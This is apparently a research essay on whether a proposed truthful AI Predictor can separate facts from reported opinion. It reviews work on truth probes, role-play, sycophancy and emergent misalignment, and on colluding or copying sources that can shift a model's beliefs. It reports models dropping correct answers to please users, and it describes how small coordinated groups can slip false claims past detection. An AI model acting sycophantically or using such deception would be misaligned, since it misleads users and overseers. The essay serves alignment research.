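Marks can indicate where claims come from, but something else has to favour the true ones. For this, Bengio and colleagues rely partly on their argument about description length, or compression. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested a related idea on networks trained from scratch. The main training text contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with nothing to mark the sources.

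Krestnikov measured how the network divided its probability between the correct solution and all the wrong ones that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(each possible wrong solution)).

A network that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, the largest network in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0%, while smaller networks showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, networks of every size showed no preference for the true rule over the false one. They scored between 43.5% and 48.8%, and closer to 50% once Krestnikov corrected for the length of the solutions.

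This result fits the compression idea, since a consistent false rule is about as short as the true one. But two further experiments that Krestnikov designed to show that compression was the cause turned out to measure something else. In one of them, the networks favoured the truth even over a consistent false rule, with a correct share of 55.6%, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. The networks were also tiny by current standards, though versions with up to 3 billion parameters still favoured the truth less when they could learn which wrong solution went with which problem.

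Contextualization would help here if it included executed computations, because those would show which rule gives the right answers. Source labels alone would let the Predictor predict what writers who use each rule would write, but would give it no basis for favoring either rule.

### Asking for the fact and for the report

Bengio and colleagues propose pairs of queries, one about the fact and one about the report, which they call *minimal pairs*. For the Flat Earth claim, the answers should be 0.01 and 0.9, respectively. If the network assigns probability w to the factual query being a question about the society, it will return 0.01 + 0.89w. An answer of 0.20 would mean that w is about 0.21.

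Such a pair reveals a misreading only if the two readings have different answers. The more worrying drift is towards reading "X is true" as "well-informed people say that X". The Flat Earth claim can't be used to detect this drift, because well-informed people also say that the claim is false. The test would need a claim on which a measurement has shown informed opinion to be wrong, and the training data would have to exclude that measurement and every later correction.

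To run their test of factual syntax on subjects known mostly from testimony, one could remove all direct observations about a field such as medicine from the training data, train a Predictor on the rest, and compare its answers with the removed observations. Their paper does not provide a trained Predictor for such tests.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran a similar test on existing language models, with the two forms in the prompt instead of the training data. The models read a short description of a scene and estimated how likely a further statement about it was. They then received new information, introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and estimated the probability again. The test covered 15 configurations of models and settings, each with 120 or 240 scenes.

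The information moved the estimates in the right direction on average in all 15 configurations. When the prompt presented it as learned, the average shift was 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Presenting it as hearsay moved the estimates 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the configurations. The difference was small for a local copy of Qwen3-8B on a set of 120 scenes, where estimates moved by 18.9 points for learned information and about 17.2 for hearsay.

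A small discount may be right, since people who describe everyday scenes usually tell the truth, and Jhang does not claim to know how large it should be. In the configurations that Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools, the hearsay version also more often moved the estimate in the wrong direction, which is harder to justify. By Bayes' rule, a report should do that only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is false, and nothing in the prompt suggested this.

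Models also respond badly to explicit information about reliability. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), versions of Gemma and Qwen answered multiple-choice questions after the prompt had named one option as the choice of a predictor with a stated accuracy. If there are four options and the predictor's mistakes fall evenly on the three wrong ones, the choice of a predictor with accuracy r should multiply the odds of the named option by 3r/(1 − r). At 25% accuracy the factor is 1, so the choice should make no difference, and at 0% it should rule the option out. Both models moved substantially towards the named option at both accuracies.

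Repetition can have a similar effect. Jhang describes work by Schuster and colleagues in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals and social media, until the less credible source repeated its claim several times. In the Flat Earth calculation, repetition by an indifferent source cancelled out. These language models did not discount repetition this way on their own, and a Predictor would have to learn to do so.

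Direct questions may also miss part of what a model has learned. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. Asked directly, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then set up a game in which a fixed rule picked the capital from eight cities, based on the models' yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after matched training on true statements.

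Some facts that seemed undamaged in direct tests also gave way to false ones in the games. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests, but those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

A second experiment used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and police had charged 24 over fires they believed were deliberate. After training on the false posts, a model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 accounts of the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The model trained on the false posts sometimes repeated the story of the arrests without the inflated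 number. A single truth variable for the whole sentence would not capture this difference, so the Predictor would need separate variables for the number of people and for what the police had done.

A Predictor that matched the posterior exactly would answer all such questions consistently, but a trained network only approximates the posterior. A minimal pair therefore also needs queries about what follows from the claim. For the Flat Earth Society's claim, one such query would ask whether gravity readings at the equator and the poles will agree, without mentioning the society or the acceleration of the ground.

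## Truth probes that reported a character's opinion

The tests on marked claims relied on what a model wrote or on the probabilities it gave to words. Some researchers have instead tried to read a truth variable directly from the network's internal state. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight and add the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies a statement as true if its activations lie far enough along that direction.

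Researchers usually train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. But labels record what people know, which may differ from what the network has learned, and people can't label statements beyond their knowledge. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore proposed *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), a way to find the direction without labels.

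### Finding truth by consistency

CCS takes a set of yes-or-no questions and answers each one both ways. "Are cats mammals?" becomes the pair x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". After adjusting the activations to remove most of the difference that the words "yes" and "no" make by themselves, it trains a probe p to minimise this loss, summed over all the questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

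The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe could achieve that by always answering 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless one probability is close to 0. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two answers of 0.5 give 0.25, and two answers of 0.9 give 1.45. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". In experiments, researchers choose the end that gives more correct answers.

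The method assumes that few things in a language model besides its knowledge meet these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions meets them, such as whether a question contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if a question has the property and 0 otherwise, and let the probe answer p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. They also proved, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, that one can turn any probe into another with the same loss and any desired set of answers.

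The proof shows only that such probes exist. CCS might never find them, and a linear probe might be unable to represent them. In practice, the probe CCS finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations.

### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and used CCS to look for a direction that separated positive reviews from negative ones. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes distinguished the two words perfectly.

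They then replaced the random words with a character. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. It ended with the question "What do you think?" and the answer "I think it is", followed by a label. CCS accurately recovered Alice's opinion but not whether the review was positive. This is opinion without voice, since the probe's output matched Alice's opinion but was only a number.

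The prompt strongly encouraged this result, because its question about what a speaker thinks came just after a statement that everyone copies Alice. Farquhar and colleagues also note that the probe may only have detected whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared twice. The activations still encoded the truth about the review, which split each of the two clusters for Alice's opinion. Probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments.

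Another experiment avoided the repeated word. The prompt showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except that she always got companies wrong because she disliked capitalism. It did not give her answer for the final text. When the topic was a company, nearly half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did relatively well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights, so whether a probe predicted the correct topic or Alice's answer depended on chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

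Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and a person's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat will also deny that it is round, and may have worked out many of the consequences.

Later methods have not solved this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) evaluated CCS and several alternatives and found none reliable across their tests. One test used mathematical problems in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. Another used statements from a fact-checking website, with prompts that asked either whether a statement was correct or which political side it favoured. Most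 methods did well when the prompt asked about politics and badly when it asked about correctness, because political leaning was the more prominent feature.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a newer method, which searches for logically consistent labels that the model can predict from one another. The researchers tested its limits with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem didn't involve the sun. Consistency can pick out a concept already prominent in a model, but it gives no reason to expect that concept to be the one the researcher wants.

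### Models trained to err for Bob

Training probes with labels helps a good deal, even when the labels come from a different context. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers made 96 of these *quirky* models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions. They then trained probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob, where the model's own answers were wrong.

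They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, while a score below 0.5 means that the probe tends to get things backwards. To show how far a probe had escaped Bob's errors, they calculated

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from probes trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling came from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a standard classifier trained on labeled contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when the researchers trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest. In that test, the floor's AUROC averaged 0.53 and the ceiling's 0.87, so recovering 75% of the gap corresponds to an AUROC of 0.79.

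CCS recovered 54% in the harder test. It recovered only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, even though the reason to use such a method is that it can learn from unlabelled data of every kind. The CCS probes trained on Alice's questions seldom switched to Bob's answers. They were weak mainly because they often separated true from false poorly, even for Alice.

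Some prompts asked what the character thought, such as whether Bob thinks a certain city is in the Northern hemisphere. On those questions the best probe still recovered 92% of the gap, so a network can retain the fact while answering a query about a speaker. In Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap, but this fell to about zero when the prompts used many different styles. Putting the same varied prompts into a standard format that ended with "Is the statement factually correct?" raised it to 52%. This is mildly encouraging for LawZero's factual syntax, though any uniform ending might have had the same effect.

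Probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth regardless of the name in the prompt, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

### Truth directions under role-play

The quirky models had learned two fixed ways of answering, but a chat model can take on many roles. A truth direction found in ordinary conversation may not track truth in all of them.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factual answers in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which a user had declared it "opposite day", so that the direction would not just follow whichever answer the model was supposed to give. They then replayed conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness, and in another, it talked about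 the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god.

The direction still separated true from false answers to general questions, but it reversed on the subjects of the conversations. In a staged argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the direction's readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. CCS usually did worse than chance on the subjects of the conversations.

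A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the Sun had very little effect on the direction. Taking part in a conversation therefore seems to matter more than reading about an unusual world. This may favour contextualization, because a record that someone made a claim is more like a story about a speaker than a role for the model to play. But Lampinen and colleagues tested few conversations and stories, and none of their texts was in LawZero's format.

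Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin, and used the model's activations to score how true it represented the characters' false beliefs to be, such as the belief that a medium called the aether transmits light waves. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. Training on 300 answers in character made the model speak convincingly as the character, but raised the scores of these false beliefs by only 0.05. The model defended these beliefs 14.2% of the time when challenged.

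More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.124, and the model then defended the beliefs 62.3% of the time. The largest change came from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. Scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible rose by 0.28. The truth direction also turned, with a cosine of about 0.58 between the old and new directions (1 would mean they were the same). A probe fitted before such training may not measure the same thing afterwards.

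It is unclear why a conversation could reverse the direction in one experiment when playing Darwin barely changed it in the other. Sturgeon and colleagues tested separate statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues tested yes-or-no answers in the model's part of a conversation. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results after moving the statements to the model's part. The two groups also used different models, subjects and lengths of text.

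In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers from models playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and true answers to the same questions from the ordinary assistant. Most earlier probes separated the two well in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

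The researchers then put both answers after the character's prompt. Some probes kept their scores, but one based on asking the model "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328. It tended to rate the flat-earther's answer as more honest than the true one. Another test used a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 and may or may not say so. Several probes got perfect scores, but one trained on simple true and false statements scored 0.621.

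The probes seem to have reported the character's opinion partly because the true answer in their training examples was often also the likely or obedient one. When the correct answer broke a formatting instruction, nearly all the earlier probes favoured the wrong answer. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on examples that included instructions to answer falsely, and it scored 0.976 when both answers came after the character's prompt. But they cannot be sure they have found everything a probe might confuse with truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on their tests for likelihood, obedience and the character's belief, yet scored only 0.171 when both answers came after the character's prompt.

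### When the opinion is the user's

A user's opinion can also lead a model to give answers it would not otherwise treat as true. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on cases in which a model had dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on one another's subjects but scored only about 0.55 on these sycophantic cases. A probe trained on all five subjects and the sycophantic cases together worked on all of them, so a general truth direction existed, but the five subjects alone had not been enough to find it.

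Another reason for caution is that a probe trained on facts about the real world also separates true from false statements about novels. One such statement is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor," which is true of the book but false of the world. For the Predictor, the factual form of this statement would have to mention the book.

Part of the problem comes from training a model to be an assistant. In Llama 70B, probes trained on the other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic answers before that training and 0.62 after it. LawZero's Predictor would not get this training, which favours the design, but 0.74 is still weak.

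In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how a user's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice science questions that it could answer correctly, and added a user's wrong opinion. They then copied activations, one layer at a time, from a run without the opinion into a run with it. This began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12 of 32, although the model does not retrieve an answer until layer 17. A small group of *attention heads*, components that move information between tokens, carried the opinion through the earlier layers. Later heads that normally retrieve the correct answer then retrieved the user's instead.

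Switching off a few early heads removed most of the agreement with the user's opinion and barely affected accuracy on questions without one. But when the user only asked "Are you sure?", a different set of heads caused the change, so there is no single place to block a user's influence. The opinion affects the answer before the model produces any text, so a truth query that asks for a number instead of a sentence would not by itself remove the effect.

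If the text contains evidence for a claim, a good probe should respond to it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probes did respond to supporting and contradicting sentences, but often also responded to context that should have made no difference.

### What ties a variable to the world

A consistent variable can track the truth, Alice's opinion or the view of a character the model is playing, and consistency alone does not show which. LawZero could reply that the Predictor's variables have names. People have to interpret the direction that CCS finds, whereas the Predictor starts from a statement and has to give it a probability.

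The statement should then get its meaning from having to fit many kinds of record at once, which Bengio and colleagues call *semantic anchoring*. They expect that a variable with some other, hidden meaning would need a longer description to fit all the records, and that the prior would penalise the extra length.

Adding measured statements to the data is a good answer to the proof about CCS. In that proof, any property h achieves a perfect loss because the loss contains no facts. With measured statements, h also has to give the right values for them, so a property such as the presence of the word "Banana" would quickly fail.

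An opinion is harder to rule out. Suppose the network has come to read "X is true" as "Alice believes X", and Alice is wrong about 1% of the measured statements. To fit the measurements, it must also store which ones she gets wrong. This takes about

−0.01 × log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 × log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits per statement,

or 81 bits for a thousand statements. If the prior halves with every extra bit, that is a heavy penalty. But if Alice is right about everything that anyone has measured, there is no such penalty, however often she is wrong about the rest. Anchoring therefore works well against the Flat Earth Society and poorly against a careful expert whose mistakes all concern things that nobody has measured.

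"Alice believes X" is also a longer statement than X, which should count against it. But the penalty may be small, since the Predictor needs a variable for Alice's beliefs anyway to explain what she writes.

Von Klinski and colleagues improved their probe by adding examples in which the true answer differed from the obedient one, and Ying and colleagues could reliably detect sycophantic answers only when the training set included them. These results suggest that the Predictor's data would need to include measurements that contradict what people say, ideally contradicting many kinds of speaker for many kinds of reason. Such measurements are common in physics and medicine but rare for people's motives.

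The prompts that Canavan and colleagues used stated clearly that the question was about factual correctness, yet most methods still returned political leaning. This counts against relying on the words "it is true that" alone to select the right variable. It doesn't refute LawZero's argument, because those methods had at most labels from a much easier task, while the Predictor would have factual records to learn from.

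Where anchoring is weak, Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to be uncertain or give no answer. This works if the network gives weight to both readings, because its answer will fall between them. If it uses only Alice's reading, it may be as confident as she is, and the probability it reports wouldn't reveal the problem.

Bengio and colleagues accept that they have not fully solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because a network might encode beliefs that never appear in the Explainer's statements. Probes could help look for them. Mallen and colleagues built a detector from probe outputs and fitted it only on Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector can flag when a network starts to work differently, but someone still has to check whether the network's answers have become false.

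## Many agreeing documents with one hidden author

Even if the variable labelled X stands for X and the Predictor computes the posterior perfectly, agents can still change the answer, as argued in the relocation objection. A short calculation shows by how much.

The Predictor has N documents under N different names, all asserting X. Nobody has measured anything that bears on X, and its prior probability is 0.5. There are two hypotheses about the authors. The first, with weight 0.99, is that they are independent people, each of whom is right with probability 0.8. The second, with weight 0.01, is that one hidden author wrote all the documents and asserts only false statements.

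If the authors are independent, the probability that they all assert X is 0.8^N when X is true and 0.2^N when X is false. If there is a hidden author, the probability is 0 when X is true and 1 when X is false. The prior of 0.5 appears in every term and cancels, so Bayes' rule gives

P(X | N documents) = (0.99 × 0.8^N) / (0.99 × 0.8^N + 0.99 × 0.2^N + 0.01).

The middle term of the denominator is negligible once N reaches 10. The results are then

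N = 10: 0.1063 / (0.1063 + 0.01) = 0.91

N = 20: 0.0114 / (0.0114 + 0.01) = 0.53

N = 30: 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.01) = 0.11.

Without the hidden author, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + 4^−N). This is above 0.999998 for N = 10 and closer to 1 for N = 20 and 30.

Unanimous agreement is evidence of a hidden author. If X is true, about six of thirty independent people who are each right four times out of five should disagree with the rest. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 800, whereas a single author can easily write thirty documents that agree. Each additional agreeing document therefore multiplies the odds of a hidden author by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and 21 documents are enough to overcome initial odds of 99 to 1 against. The probability of X is highest after four documents, at 0.97, and the fifth lowers it.

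The hidden author might instead assert X whether or not it is true. Such an author adds 0.01 to the numerator and 0.02 to the denominator, whereas a liar adds 0.01 to the denominator only. For N = 30, this gives 0.0112 / 0.0212 = 0.53. If the hidden author is as reliable as everyone else but has published the same opinion thirty times, that author adds 0.008 to the numerator and 0.01 to the denominator, which gives 0.82.

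| Documents | No hidden author | Hidden author right 80% of the time | Hidden author indifferent to the truth | Hidden author who always lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | above 0.999998 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 20 | above 0.999998 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 30 | above 0.999998 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.11 |

As the number of documents grows, the last three columns approach 0.8, 0.5 and 0. In this limit, all the documents together provide only as much evidence as one statement by the hidden author.

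### With and without the hidden author

A hypothesis that started with a weight of 1% has lowered the probability of X from near-certainty to 0.11. The relocation objection is therefore right that a hypothesis containing an agent can overturn the answer to a truth query, even when the query is phrased as a factual question and the answer is only a number. But the liar only influences the answer and does not voice an opinion through it, since the liar wanted readers to believe X and the Predictor now assigns X a lower probability.

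Removing hypotheses with hidden agents from the Predictor's model of the world, in order to protect it, would make it very easy to deceive. Anyone who published ten documents under ten names could make it assign odds of about a million to one in favour of any claim. With thirty documents, it would take ten independent measurements, each favouring not-X by 99 to 1, to bring the probability of X below one half. A Predictor that allows for the liar is much easier to correct. If X is true after all, a single measurement favouring it by 99 to 1 raises the probability from 0.11 to 0.92.

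The result also depends on which hidden authors the model includes. A liar who knew about the calculation could write 24 documents for X and 6 against it. The liar in the model never asserts anything true, so the Predictor would rule him out and become almost certain of X. If the model also included a liar who fakes disagreement in these proportions, with the same weight of 0.01, the documents would fit him exactly as well as independent authors. The Predictor would then give X a probability of 0.99, which would still be wrong, but the documents alone could never make it more confident than that.

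Someone could also post thirty crude copies of a true claim to discredit it. If people who do this and ordinary liars each get half of the 0.01 weight, the answer for N = 30 is 0.55 instead of 0.11.

### Learning who is reliable

The calculation took the figure of 0.8 as given, but statisticians have long had methods for estimating such figures without knowing the right answers. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) present a model that estimates each observer's error rates from patient records, where different observers make different mistakes and the true answer may not be available.

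Stan's *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, a chapter of the manual for a statistical programming language, sets out the model in full. Each item i has a true category that nobody observes, and category k occurs with frequency π_k. When the true category is k, rater j gives answer y with probability θ_j,k(y). If y_ij is the answer that rater j gave for item i, the probability of all the ratings is

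P(ratings) = Π over items i of [Σ over categories k of π_k × Π over raters j of θ_j,k(y_ij)].

When the categories are "true" and "false", the unobserved category is a latent truth variable, like the Predictor's. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers, often the raters' majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each rater errs, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle.

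Later researchers applied the idea to websites under the name *truth discovery*. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) gives each claim a true-or-false variable and each source two error rates, one for asserting falsehoods and one for omitting truths. In its example, IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint in the cast of a Harry Potter film. Netflix lists only Radcliffe, and an invented site called BadSource.com lists Radcliffe, Watson and Johnny Depp. Majority voting correctly rejects Depp, but it also rejects Grint. If the model has learned that Netflix often omits cast members and that BadSource.com adds false ones, it can accept Grint and still reject Depp.

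A version of this *latent truth model*, run on data from 879 online booksellers, correctly classified 99.5% of the authorship claims about 100 books whose authors the researchers had checked by hand. This is encouraging for LawZero, because the model recovered the truth from what amount to communication acts, without any measurements. But booksellers have no particular reason to lie about who wrote a book. Both models also assume that sources err independently once the truth is fixed, so they include the hypothesis that had weight 0.99 in the calculation but not the one that had 0.01.

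### All honest or all lying

These models have another weakness, even when the sources are independent. For any assignment of truth values and source accuracies that fits the data, reversing every truth value and changing each source's accuracy from a to 1 − a gives every record exactly the same probability. Statisticians call this *label swapping*.

In the example with thirty documents, the documents have a probability of 0.8^30 if X is true and each author is right with probability 0.8. They have the same probability if X is false and each author is right with probability 0.2. If the Predictor starts with even odds between these two levels of accuracy, its answer will be 0.5 whether it has thirty documents or thirty thousand. If it starts with a probability of 0.99 on the more accurate authors, its answer will stay at about 0.99.

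More questions don't help either. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, showed how to rank sources by how their answers to many yes-or-no questions vary together. If true and false answers are equally common, and sources i and j have accuracies a_i and a_j (averaged over true and false cases), the covariance of their answers is

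(2a_i − 1)(2a_j − 1).

Accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and accuracies of 0.2 and 0.3 give the same product, (−0.6) × (−0.4). The data can therefore show that the first source differs more from chance than the second, but not whether it is the best source or the worst. Parisi and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that most sources are better than random.

The other models use the prior for the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues assume that sources rarely assert falsehoods, because without this assumption their model "could flip every truth while still achieving high likelihood". Stan's documentation suggests a prior that, for yes-or-no questions, makes each rater right about five times in six on average. So these methods infer truth from testimony together with an assumption that people are mostly right.

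The assumption is usually reasonable, and measurements can replace it. Suppose the same thirty authors answered another question that was later settled by measurement, and 24 were right. This favours an accuracy of 0.8 over 0.2 by a factor of 4^18, or about 69 billion. One measured question is therefore enough to tell whether these authors are generally honest or generally lying.

But it is enough only if they behave the same way on both questions. The hidden author could be honest about everything that anyone can check and lie only about X. Semantic anchoring left the same gap for the careful expert whose errors all concern unmeasured things, except that here the variable has its intended meaning and the evidence about it is misleading.

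### Shared mistakes

Sources that copy from one another violate the independence assumption. A model that detects the copying can count thirty copies as roughly one statement. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to detect copying from the data alone. Shared wrong answers suggest copying, because a question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources will often agree on the right answer but seldom on the same wrong one.

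Let ε be the probability that a source is wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the probability that a copier copies a given answer instead of finding its own. The probability that two sources give the same wrong answer is

ε² / n if they are independent,

cε + (1 − c) × ε² / n if one copies the other.

Dong and colleagues used ε = 0.2, n = 100 and c = 0.8 for a set of online bookstores. With these settings, the probability that two sources make the same mistake is 0.0004 if they are independent and 0.16 if one copies the other. Copying therefore makes a single shared mistake 400 times as likely, but a shared right answer only 1.2 times as likely.

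A bare yes-or-no claim has only one possible wrong answer, so n = 1 and the factor of 400 falls to 4.2. A Predictor that compared only whether people affirmed or denied X would have much weaker evidence of copying. But the documents also contain names, dates, figures and phrasing, which can be wrong in many ways, and Bengio and colleagues' records keep the wording.

Finding the copiers requires knowing which answers are mistakes, which in turn requires knowing who copied, so Dong and colleagues alternate between the two problems. In their example, five sources give the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about everyone, and two others copy from a source that makes mistakes. Majority voting gets three employers wrong. Once the method detects the copying, it counts the two copiers and their source as about 1.24 votes in total, and only one employer is still wrong. Giving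 more weight to accurate sources corrects that answer too.

The model has to allow for copying from the start. Otherwise, the most copied source can win the first vote, and its copiers then seem to share only correct answers. In one of Dong and colleagues' simulations, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than majority voting. In data from real bookstores, majority voting found the correct list of authors for 71% of a sample of 100 books. Estimating accuracy alone raised this to 79%, allowing for copying alone to 83%, and doing both to 87%.

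Another experiment tested deliberate deception. A group of falsifiers, made up of a ringleader and copiers, all gave the same false answer to a target question, against 25 ordinary sources. When the copiers copied everything from the ringleader, even 1,000 of them could not change one answer, because the copying was obvious. When they copied half of their answers from a ringleader who was often wrong and chose the rest at random, six falsifiers were enough. In the most efficient group, the ringleader was right about everything except the target question, and the copiers copied 80% of the time. That group needed only four members to change one answer, but more than 700 to change five.

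These numbers depend on the simulation, but the pattern fits the calculation with thirty documents. Crude repetition is easy to discount, and coordinated lying about many things can be detected from the shared mistakes. A small group with a good record that lies about one thing is much harder to detect.

### Groups that agree, with or without a plan

Sources can agree for bad reasons without conspiring. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) applied truth discovery to 13 AI agents that answered multiple-choice questions. Six were versions of the same weak model, Llama 3.2, and scored 43% to 49% on a sample from the MMLU benchmark. Four were versions of Qwen2.5 and scored 76% to 83%.

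A majority vote of all the agents scored 62.4%. The Dawid–Skene method scored 50.0% because it treated the six Llama agents' agreement as a sign of reliability and ranked them first. It beat majority voting when simulated agents made independent errors, so the shared errors caused its low score.

Berti-Equille then counted all the agents with the same base model as about one vote, which raised the score to 71.6%. But this correction helps only if the largest group is wrong more often than the rest. In random selections of agents, it beat majority voting 98% of the time on MMLU when the largest group was not the most accurate, but lost 84% of the time when that group was the most accurate. Berti-Equille tested two statistics that might have distinguished these cases without any right answers, but neither worked reliably. Knowing the right answers to 20 questions helped more than any way of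 combining the votes, because one could then choose the agent that had done best on them.

This is a milder form of the label-swap problem. Agreement can show that sources belong together, but not whether they are right. The Predictor can therefore again learn more from a few measurements than from a lot of testimony.

The same paper also tested a method like that of Dong and colleagues, which looks for shared mistakes, against a planted group that always gave the same wrong answer. When the group was in the majority, the method failed because it used the group's answers as its estimate of the truth and so didn't detect them as mistakes. Discounting by base model still worked when the group's common origin was recorded. When the group hid its origin, discounting agents that often agreed, whether right or wrong, recovered about 72% of the answers. LawZero's source labels could help in the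 same way, but only if they reveal the common origin, which thirty invented names would hide.

Conspirators who coordinate on many questions leave a statistical trace. If the sources are independent, a single factor, the truth, explains how their answers vary together. Parisi and colleagues proved that a cartel promoting its own answers adds a second factor, and that their method can withstand a small enough cartel. But a cartel that lies about only one question would barely affect the pattern. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a paper on combining measurements that people collect with their phones, notes that standard methods tolerate many bad contributors who act separately but can fail when just over half of those working on a task collude.

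Considering every possible conspiracy is also impractical. R sources can form 2^R possible groups, which is over a billion for thirty sources. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) narrows the same kind of search, over groups of reviewers, by first grouping people with similar research interests or shared institutions. In LawZero's design, the Explainer would have to do the narrowing. Requirement 4.6 makes it propose that a reported claim is true, but does not make it propose that the reports have a common author. If the Explainer never proposes a common author, a prediction that relies on its proposals may be close to the value in the table's column for no hidden author, even if the exact posterior is 0.11.

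Asking several models does not give independent answers if they all read the same material. *Lying with Truths* (2026) simulates a social media feed in which colluding accounts create a false consensus for a language model that answers users' questions. One check in the simulation is a majority vote among several such models. If these models all rely on the same feed, they can share its errors.

### Warranted shifts and biased ones

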